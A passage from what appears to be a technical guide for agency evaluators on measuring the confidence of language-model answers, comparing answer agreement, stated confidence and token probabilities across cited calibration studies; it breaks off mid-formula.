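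$$\text{cost} = Q \times n \times (t_{\text{in}}\,c_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,c_{\text{out}})$$

where $Q$ is the number of questions, $t$ is the number of tokens per call and $c$ is the price per token. Take round figures for illustration, to be replaced with those on the vendor's current price list: $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If each question takes 500 tokens and each reply 3,000, most of them hidden reasoning, the test costs $620. At a higher reasoning effort that produces 15,000 tokens per reply, it costs about $3,000. At the lower effort, 100 calls per question would cost $3,100. For a government test these are modest sums, probably less than the cost of having experts write the questions.

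Output length therefore drives the cost, but capping it to save money can ruin the test. When Bahuguna tried Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, with caps of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, it used all its tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer. At 8,192 tokens it answered 59% of the time. These trials used only a handful of questions, but any evaluator can run the same check before paying for 8,000 calls.

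Another way to reduce the number of calls is to stop asking once the answers agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) mainly tested whether agreement predicts accuracy, using 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 answers per question. A stopping rule would have needed an average of 20 calls per question instead of 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer. Stopping early works for choosing an answer but is less suitable for measuring calibration, because stopping when the answers agree raises the measured share of matching answers.

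### Fixed temperatures and changing models

Lowering the sampling temperature raises agreement even when the model stays the same. Althoubi sampled at a temperature of 0.6, Bahuguna at 0.7, and Ni and colleagues at 1, so their agreement figures aren't directly comparable.

If the vendor fixes the temperature, the evaluator still sees the variation that analysts will see, which matters most for judging the tool. But the evaluator can't match the setting of a published study or a rival model, or raise the temperature after 20 identical answers to see whether other answers come up easily. The answers also don't show what temperature produced them, so if agreement rises between March and June, the cause could be a new sampling setting or a changed model. When Ding repeated part of the study on three Claude models, he couldn't control the temperature and had to assume that separate queries were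 independent.

Rewording the question between calls is a partial substitute for repeating identical calls. It measures how much the answer depends on phrasing, so the share of matching answers can't be treated as the share that identical calls would give.

Changes to the hosted model can distort the share more severely. If a model always answers "4th Brigade" and the vendor replaces it halfway through the test with a version that always answers "9th Brigade", the evaluator would record an agreement of 0.5, even though neither version ever varies its answer. Making all 20 calls for one question before moving to the next avoids mixing the two versions' answers, but then different questions may test different models, and the evaluator could not tell this from the data.

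It is probably better to run the whole test in 20 rounds, over as short a period as possible, and save the time and model version with each reply. The evaluator can then compare the first ten rounds with the last ten. If the majority answer changes on far more questions than chance would explain, the model or its settings have changed. The course participants in Ding's study hadn't recorded model versions and nobody could recover them afterwards, so Ding reran 48 questions on dated versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and got the same overall pattern.

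### Agreement on a wrong answer

Repeated answers can only reveal errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a brigade moved after the model's training data was collected, the model may name the old garrison in all 20 calls. It may be just as consistent in repeating a false claim that appears on many websites. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such systematic errors.

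Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.36 to 0.54. Much of that drop follows from the definition, since an answer that never varies gets the lowest possible entropy. Two other results are more informative. Token scores and P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors, so the problem isn't limited to measures of agreement. And larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

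Newer models make such errors too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, many from professional exams. They mostly altered each question between calls, for instance by rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, which gave the model more chances to change its answer than plain repetition would. Even so, 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency score of 0.8 or more, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

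The consistent group contained 60% of the errors, but also about 90% of all the answers. By the paper's counts, 5.8% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others, so agreement did separate stronger answers from weaker ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, found that agreement over five samples flagged errors better than any of the less compute-intensive signals it tested, on both trivia and maths.

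High agreement is much weaker evidence of a correct answer on harder questions. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often, but it was slightly more accurate. Some of GPQA's official answers may be faulty, which would inflate the error rate a little. In Bahuguna's tests, Qwen2.5-7B was right 53% of the time when at least three-quarters of its answers agreed. Llama-3-8B was right only 29% of the time at that level, no better than when its answers were scattered, though its accuracy was close to chance throughout.

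Answers with an agreement of 0.8 or more were correct 94% of the time in the finance study and 52% of the time on GPQA. The models and exact measures differ, but the difficulty of the questions probably explains most of the gap. An evaluator can't treat the level of agreement as the probability that an answer is correct without first checking it on questions like the agency's own.

Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more uniform. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B on a ten-option knowledge test, the chance of a match rose from 59% to 77%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so it did little overall damage to agreement as a measure of confidence. On the four tests other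 than the main maths set, agreement had an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning and 0.89 without it.

Some repeated errors come from the question format. When Ding shuffled the order of the options on 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. The sample is small and the margins of error overlap, but evaluators can take this precaution without making extra calls by shuffling the options each time and converting the letters back to the original order before counting.

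Asking a second model can catch some of the errors that a model repeats consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Evidence from closed models is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option in 10 of the 14 cases where both got a GPQA question wrong. Disagreement between two vendors' models is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

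### Splitting a long document into claims

A staff estimate, in which a military staff assesses a situation and compares courses of action, contains dozens of claims. Asking a model for the same estimate 20 times would produce 20 different documents, so grouping whole documents by meaning would show no agreement even if all 20 shared every important fact.

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this problem in biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They computed the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim and averaged it over the questions. This average identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to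 be true.

Applying this to an estimate with 60 claims and three questions per claim takes 540 calls, plus those for the grouping. Military documents also pose difficulties that biographies mostly don't. A claim that a river crossing will take 36 hours may depend on a water level assumed three pages earlier, which the question has to include. The method also tests only the claims in the document, so it can't detect that an estimate overlooks a reserve brigade. The evaluator can catch some omissions by generating the whole estimate several times and looking for claims that appear in only some versions.

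Confidence in a document can't be calculated from confidence in its individual claims alone. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* about systems that work through a task in many steps, where errors in different steps are linked, and it also applies to linked claims. If ten claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 35% if they are independent, but 90% if they are always either all true or all false. An evaluator who needs a confidence figure for the estimate's main recommendation should measure agreement on it directly. If 13 of 20 complete estimates recommend the northern crossing, the agreement is 0.65.

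## Confidence the model states

Measuring agreement on a recommendation can take 20 complete staff estimates. It is much cheaper to have the model write one estimate and state how likely its recommendation is to be right. The request and reply are ordinary text, so the method works even with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Stated confidence doesn't depend on prefill, visible reasoning or any API field that a vendor can remove. Anthropic's replacement for prefill restricts the answer to a fixed list of values, which can be confidence levels. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) calls stated confidence the only confidence measure available for many widely used models. Answer agreement is also available for those models, but it takes more than one call. A vendor could take stated confidence away only by training the model not to give a figure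 or by blocking the question. But each new version of a model may use the figures differently, and the API wouldn't show the change.

### Ways to ask

The simplest way is to ask for the answer and a number together. The position of the number matters, because the model can only use the text that comes before it. *CALIBER* separates a figure that the model writes before reasoning from one that it writes after answering:

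$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{correct} \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{correct} \mid x, r, a)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. In the garrison example, if the 4th Brigade is the right answer, a perfectly calibrated model would state 69% before it starts reasoning. If its reasoning leads to the 9th Brigade, it ought to state much less than 69% afterwards, although to do so it would have to detect that it may have made a mistake. The early figure helps an agency decide whether to give the tool a question, and the later one helps an analyst decide whether to trust the answer.

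The evaluator can also ask for a confidence rating in a second call that shows the model its answer. This keeps the request for confidence from affecting the answer, and lets the evaluator collect several ratings of the same answer. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models judge an answer more favourably when it appears as their own reply, so the layout of the second call affects the rating. Also, if the second call opens a new conversation, a reasoning model no longer has its hidden reasoning from the first. An evaluator should set up the second call the same way for every question.

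A third way is to ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each. Wang and colleagues compared asking for a single number with two alternatives. They asked either for the two best guesses or for a probability distribution over all possible answers, including "None of the above" when the question was open-ended. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1 on up to 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests. MedQA and MedXpertQA are medical, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects.

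| Test (accuracy) | ECE: one number | ECE: two guesses | ECE: distribution | AUROC: one number | AUROC: two guesses | AUROC: distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (94%) | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.679 | 0.822 | 0.812 |
| MMLU-Pro (about 80%) | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.715 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| MedXpertQA (about 40%) | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.551 | 0.583 | 0.656 |

Asking for alternatives improved the ranking on all three tests, but its effect on expected calibration error (ECE) depended on difficulty. Because the probabilities must add up to one, any probability given to the alternatives leaves less for the top answer. This corrects overconfidence on hard questions but can produce underconfidence on easy ones, which would explain why the distribution did worst on MedQA. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern, with an ECE on MedQA of 0.096 for the distribution and 0.029 for the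 single number. The distribution also used the most tokens.

A model can state its confidence in words instead of a number. Kumaran used a scale of ten labelled levels, as did *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Labels can help when a model gives nearly every answer the same number. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98% of its answers a score of 100 on a numeric scale, but its labelled ratings still varied. Intelligence analysts may misread the labels, because Yoon and colleagues' top label, "Almost certain", covers 90–100%, while analysts trained on ODNI's directive will read it as 95–99%.

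The evaluator can also leave confidence out of the prompt and have a second model rate how much the reply hedges, as Tao and colleagues did. This works on answers a tool has already given, but the second model's errors affect the score. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave a second model only the reasoning text of an open-weight model, and the second model recovered confidence figures very similar to the first model's own. An evaluator of a closed model gets at most a summary of the reasoning, and nobody seems to have tested whether a summary is enough.

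### One prompt and its scoring

A prompt on the pattern of Yoon and colleagues' might read:

> Which brigade occupies the garrison at the river port? Work out the answer step by step. Then assess how likely your answer is to be correct and choose one of the ten levels listed below. End with a single line in the form "Answer: … Confidence: …".

The list of levels would follow, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". A short script extracts the answer and the level from the last line, and the evaluator uses the midpoint of that level's range as the confidence, so "Almost certain" becomes 0.95. A person or a second model then compares the answer with the official one. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for this.

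Suppose 200 questions produce these replies.

| Level chosen | Confidence | Replies | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.95 | 120 | 96 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.85 | 60 | 39 | 65% | 0.20 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.75 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.25 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.175. The Brier score is 0.221, which is worse than the 0.199 from assigning every answer a confidence of 72.5%, the overall accuracy. Replacing the three confidence figures with the accuracies in the table would lower the Brier score to 0.189, although the evaluator should fit the replacements on one set of questions and test them on another. The AUROC is about 0.62 with either set of figures.

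### What the number is

When a model writes "95%", the software picks those tokens the same way it picks all the others, using the probabilities the model computes from the text so far. In the notation above, it draws the figure $c$ from $p(c \mid x, r, a)$. The answer's token score comes from a different distribution, $p(a \mid x, r)$, and no step in the calculation makes $c$ match that score. A model could give an answer a probability of 0.3 and then write that it is 95% sure.

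Any link between the confidence a model states and its answer's chance of being right therefore has to come from training. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) lists other influences on stated confidence, including the wording of the prompt and the fluency of the preceding reasoning. It adds that stated confidence is still worth measuring because users act on it wherever it comes from.

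Post-training has a large effect on the confidence a model states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared versions of the same models with and without it. The post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B stated about 88% confidence on average, while the versions without post-training averaged below 70% in every test. Training can also make stated confidence more accurate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training Llama-3-8B for calibration. Before this training, the model put its correct answers and many of its wrong ones in the highest confidence range. Afterwards, many of the errors were in the lowest range, so the training had not simply lowered confidence on every answer.

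### Round figures and ties

Models, like people, tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose the 85% or 95% level for more than 80% of its answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time.

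This produces many ties. Pairing each of the 145 correct answers above with each of the 55 wrong ones gives 7,975 pairs, and in 40% of them both answers have the same confidence. Ties also limit the choice of threshold, so an operator could automate 60%, 90% or all of the 200 answers, but no share in between.

Sun and colleagues counted the available thresholds for nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. The models' stated confidence took between 1 and 13 levels, depending on the model and test, and GPT-5-nano gave the same figure every time. Stated confidence still separated questions whose true answer was yes from those whose true answer was no quite well, with an average score of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. But much of that score reflects the models' accuracy, because a model that answers correctly will separate the two groups even if it states 95% confidence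 in every answer.

Multiple-choice questions can make a coarse confidence scale look better than it is. Yoon and colleagues noticed that overconfident models tended to state 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they picked the closest option instead. The missing answer was a sign that the model had made a mistake. An analyst's question usually comes without options, so the model wouldn't have this clue.

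Averaging several stated confidences can break ties, but the average is meaningful only in some cases. Suppose 20 calls return "4th Brigade" 14 times, with 95% confidence each time, and "9th Brigade" six times, with 90%. The plain average is 93.5%, but it mixes confidence in two incompatible answers. If the evaluator instead counts only the confidence stated for the 4th Brigade and enters zero for the other calls, the average is 0.665. This is almost the same as the share of calls that gave that answer, 0.70, so the stated confidence adds very little.

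Averaging makes more sense when the answer is fixed and the model rates it several times in separate calls. At a temperature of 1, this average approaches the score that Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated from the probabilities of the digits, so an evaluator can estimate that score without token probabilities. Averaging also gives finer thresholds, as their method did, but it doesn't reduce overconfidence, because a model that writes 95% in every call will still average 95%.

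Varying the prompt adds information, but the results are mixed. Sun and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question in ten paraphrased forms and used cases with known answers to fit a formula to the ten stated confidences. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the ranking score (the area under the precision–recall curve) from 0.799 to 0.952 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On a biomedical test, where the model was already much more accurate, the score fell from 0.943 to 0.790. For GPT-5-nano, which kept stating the same confidence, the ten extra calls made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues had better results when they sampled up to 16 chains of reasoning per question and combined their distribution prompt with agreement among the answers.

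### What the figure tracks

If a model's stated confidence simply reported its token probabilities, API users could use it in place of the probabilities that vendors withhold. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, using trivia questions and the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activations just after the answer explained 38%.

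They changed the model's activations at particular points in the text to find out where its confidence rating comes from. The rating fell when they copied activations from a low-confidence question to the token after a high-confidence answer. Similar changes at the point where the model begins its answer had no effect. They conclude that the model assesses its answer right after writing it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. The pattern also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and mostly held in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

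Stated confidence carries information that token probabilities lack. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities predicted Gemma's judgement with an AUROC of 0.668, which rose to 0.832 when the researchers added stated confidence. Among wrong answers alone, token probabilities did no better than chance (0.481), but stated confidence reached 0.737, so it helped predict which errors the model would recognise. Gemma still judged 68% of its wrong answers to be correct.

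These results concern the model's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer is correct. In predicting correctness, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 in that experiment and token probabilities had 0.76. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), from the same research group, also reports information beyond token probabilities, but in that paper the information helps predict when a model will decline to answer.

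Kumaran's June 2026 paper compares the two kinds of prediction. In the first phase, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that another task would follow. In the second, it saw its answer again and either committed to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or abstained, which replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran then calculated each confidence signal's AUROC for predicting the decision to commit and for predicting correctness, and took the difference.

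The table covers four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) answering two multiple-choice tests without reasoning. A positive gap means the signal predicted the decision better than correctness.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap between decision and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
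| Token score after temperature scaling | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in nearly every case. The token score predicted correctness about as well as the decision, or better, in seven of eight cases.

A gap like this can arise even when the stated figure does estimate correctness. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence was below 60%, that figure would predict the decision perfectly but correctness less well, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is sometimes wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the token score could account for. If the remainder were only noise, it should have predicted neither the decision nor correctness. For the labelled scale, it predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but correctness with only 0.49.

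The result supports Kumaran's reading that stated confidence partly measures the model's readiness to stand behind an answer. The evidence covers only questions where the token score is a good guide to correctness, and other kinds of questions might reveal useful information that this test missed. Kumaran also doesn't claim that stated confidence is uninformative, since it identified correct answers better than chance.

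A model's stated confidence and its tendency to decline questions appear to come from the same internal state, so they could agree closely even if both were poor guides to whether an answer is correct. If a vendor shows that its model declines to answer when its stated confidence is low, this is therefore weak evidence that the confidence figures can be trusted. The evaluator still has to compare the figures with how often the answers are correct.

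Miao and Ungar looked for the same separation inside smaller models. They studied the Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B families on four sets of questions covering maths, general knowledge and common misconceptions. For each question, they measured how often the model was right over 50 attempts. They then fitted two linear formulas that used the model's activations, one to estimate this success rate and the other to estimate the model's stated confidence. Each formula corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer, although the first formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured success rate.

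They conclude that the model has information about its likely accuracy but doesn't use it when it states a figure. The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. Two formulas with perpendicular directions can also give correlated estimates if the activations are correlated. A second result is harder to dismiss. When they used the same method of comparing questions with high and low values, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine of up to +0.26 if the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but as low as −0.63 if it did both in one reply. This is a reason to try asking for confidence in a separate call, at least with a small non-reasoning model, though the cosines don't show how much the stated figures would improve.

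The apparent conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' work may come from differences in set-up. Miao and Ungar's detailed analysis uses a 7-billion-parameter model without post-training, which often rated a question before answering it. Gemma 3 27B is a larger, post-trained assistant that rated finished answers. An agency's tool is more like Gemma in this respect. But the evidence that the stated figure reflects a genuine self-assessment comes largely from one group at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma. Independent replication on other vendors' models would add a lot.

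### Whether reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than non-reasoning models. They compared six open-weight reasoning models with non-reasoning assistants built on the same four 32-billion-parameter base models, using 1,000 questions from each of six sets. The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The improvement isn't only due to higher accuracy. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly and its non-reasoning counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

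Their tables give identical figures in every column for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. One set is probably a copying error, so the count of 33 may be slightly off. The researchers also had to insert text into the reasoning of three models, which otherwise rarely assessed their confidence. An evaluator can't do this through an API that hides the reasoning and rejects prefill.

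Podolak and Verma varied the amount of reasoning within one model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, using 270 questions. When they made it answer immediately, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, 200 tokens barely changed the accuracy but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. They suggest that reasoning lets the model come across alternative answers, much as repeated sampling does, and that its stated confidence summarizes them. The sample is small, and a model trained to reason may do unusually badly when it isn't allowed to.

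Other studies link the training of reasoning models to less accurate confidence. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward as the model attempts many problems. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, training does not correct the stated confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B this way raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and raised a measure that counts only overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, stated confidence on programming tasks clusters at a few values, which are the same for right and wrong answers, even when the training rewards calibration.

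These findings are compatible because the studies changed different things. Podolak and Verma changed the text that came before the stated confidence without changing the model's parameters. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* changed the parameters but kept the model in its non-reasoning mode, so the benefit of long reasoning couldn't appear. Yoon and colleagues compared finished products, which differ in both respects, and the net effect was positive.

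The points of comparison also differ. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary assistants, which are badly overconfident, so a model can do better than they do and still be overconfident. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the reasoning models tested, rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

The type of reasoning also affects calibration. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* links longer reasoning to overconfidence, but it controlled the length through prompt instructions, such as telling the model to write two or three sentences first. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, ordinary assistants didn't become better calibrated as their prompted reasoning went on, and some became worse. The reasoning models improved steadily, and their calibration dropped when the researchers removed the parts where they explored alternatives or went back over earlier steps. Telling a tool to "think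 step by step" therefore doesn't replace using a reasoning model.

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think, on four tests of varying difficulty. Stated confidence still predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 cases, with a median gap of 0.16. Stated confidence did compare better with token probabilities than in the earlier experiment, and was the better predictor of correctness in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compute both. This is partly because a reasoning model's token score is a poor signal, as the garrison example showed.

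### Why training struggles to spread the figures out

A developer can reward honest figures directly. One common scheme gives a model 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence $c$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - (c - p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

This is highest when $c = p$, so an ideal learner would end up stating its true chance of being right.

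*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) explains why training falls short in practice. The researchers sampled ten replies per maths problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any such training. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers received high figures too. They call this starting distribution the model's confidence prior. Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise figures that the model writes. If a model states 0.3 once in a thousand replies and the training samples eight replies per question, 0.3 will come up for fewer than one question in a hundred. The paper proves that the less often the model writes a figure, the weaker the push towards it, in direct proportion.

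Training Qwen3-8B with the reward above lowered its ECE but didn't improve its AUROC. The model had mostly moved its stated confidence among a few high values, which brought the average closer to its accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence also hardly responded to difficulty. On a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

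The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each reply's target confidence is the average of the share of correct replies and the reply's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies are correct, the target is 0.8 for each correct reply and 0.3 for each wrong one. The model then trains on examples spread evenly over all the target values, so that it already states low confidence values when reinforcement learning begins. It learns confidence from every reply but reasoning only from correct ones. Across 16 tests and five reinforcement learning methods, CalibSFT lowered calibration error and improved ranking at about the same accuracy.

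CalibSFT changes the model's parameters, so it requires training access. An agency that runs an open-weight model could apply it, given enough questions with known answers. Only the vendor could apply it to a closed model, because an evaluator with API access can change the prompt but can't change the model's prior.

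## Which signal is better calibrated

Much of the apparent conflict between the best-known early comparisons of these signals comes from differences in what they measured. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) favoured stated confidence, while *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) favoured agreement among repeated answers. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found token probabilities more accurate, especially on less common questions.

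Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They reported that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' "conditional probabilities". But many vendors didn't return token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer instead. They therefore compared stated confidence with answer agreement, not with token probabilities. The table shows GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE).

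| Signal | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with probabilities, highest taken | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

For Claude 1 and Llama 2, agreement among repeated answers was better than any form of stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This was true for both trivia and science questions.

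Xiong and colleagues used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 2 70B and eight question sets, but they directly compared agreement with stated confidence only for GPT-3.5 on five of the sets. Agreement among five answers had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.652 for a single reply giving several guesses and their probabilities, and 0.564 for a single confidence figure stated after step-by-step reasoning. But the several guesses had a slightly better ECE than agreement (0.178 against 0.187).

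Most of the AUROC lead for agreement between repeated answers comes from the school maths problems in GSM8K, where it scored 0.927 and asking for several guesses scored 0.585. On the other four datasets, their average AUROCs are 0.68 and 0.67, and asking for several guesses has the lower ECE (0.17 against 0.22). The two studies' results are therefore fairly similar outside mathematics. Calculation errors probably vary more from run to run than false beliefs do, so repeated answers expose them better.

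The best-calibrated method in Xiong and colleagues' tests combined the two signals. They asked GPT-4 for several guesses in each of five calls, then fitted a probability to each answer from the order of the guesses. This lowered the average ECE from 0.120 for plain agreement to 0.069 and left AUROC almost unchanged. The method needs only the model's text output, so it would work on a closed model.

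Ni and colleagues compared stated confidence with token scores on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two versions of GPT-3.5. Each model gave a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". To convert the continuous token scores to the same two labels, the researchers chose a cut-off using a fifth of the questions and treated every answer on the confident side as certain. They measured alignment, the share of questions where "certain" went with a right answer or "uncertain" with a wrong one. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, alignment was 0.66 to 0.73 for token scores and 0.45 to 0.63 for the models' own labels.

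The gap was wider on questions that asked for a child of a named person, which are less common than questions about a celebrity's parents. The chat version of GPT-3.5 had an alignment of 0.882 with token scores and 0.680 with its own labels. It answered only 13% of these questions correctly, so labelling every answer uncertain would have given an alignment of 0.868. Applying the cut-off to the token scores classed 93% of answers as uncertain. Most of the token score's advantage came from fitting the cut-off to questions that the model usually gets wrong, and the researchers made no such adjustment to the stated labels. They note that the best cut-off varies a lot between question sets and that choosing one requires similar questions with known answers.

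### Hedging rated by a second model

In the largest comparison, from May 2025, Tao and colleagues tested 80 models, with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro. They computed a confidence score from token probabilities over the whole response, asked each model to state its confidence as a number, and had Llama 4 Maverick rate the hedging in the reply. The hedging ratings had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the other two signals across models and tasks. GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while the less accurate Qwen3-235B gave more reliable confidence estimates.

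The study left out answer agreement, the signal that Xiong and colleagues preferred, so it can't show whether hedging would beat it. Its token-score results may also cover fewer models than its other results, because the 80 models include Anthropic's Claude 3, which apparently never came with token probabilities.

The smallest models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of doubt. The judge tended to rate such replies as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong. That raised the AUROC of hedging, even though the judge was detecting badly formed replies rather than doubt. This effect should be small with the capable models an agency would buy.

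### The same answer after different prompts

All these studies changed several things at once, including the prompt, the answers and the scoring method. Kim and Kang held the answers fixed. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning and Ministral-3-8B) on four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), giving 20 pairings. Each model answered each question once, using Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct.

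The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the judgment of correctness fixed. They fed the answer back to the model after three different texts and recorded the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities each time. Any change in the token score therefore came from the text before the answer.

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
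| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The question alone, with the reply opening "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The prompt that produced the answer, with the reply opening "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence, the same throughout | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

For each metric $M$ and preceding text $X$, they defined the gap between the two signals as

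$$g_X^M = M(c_{\text{verb}}, y) - M(c_{\text{tok}}^X, y)$$

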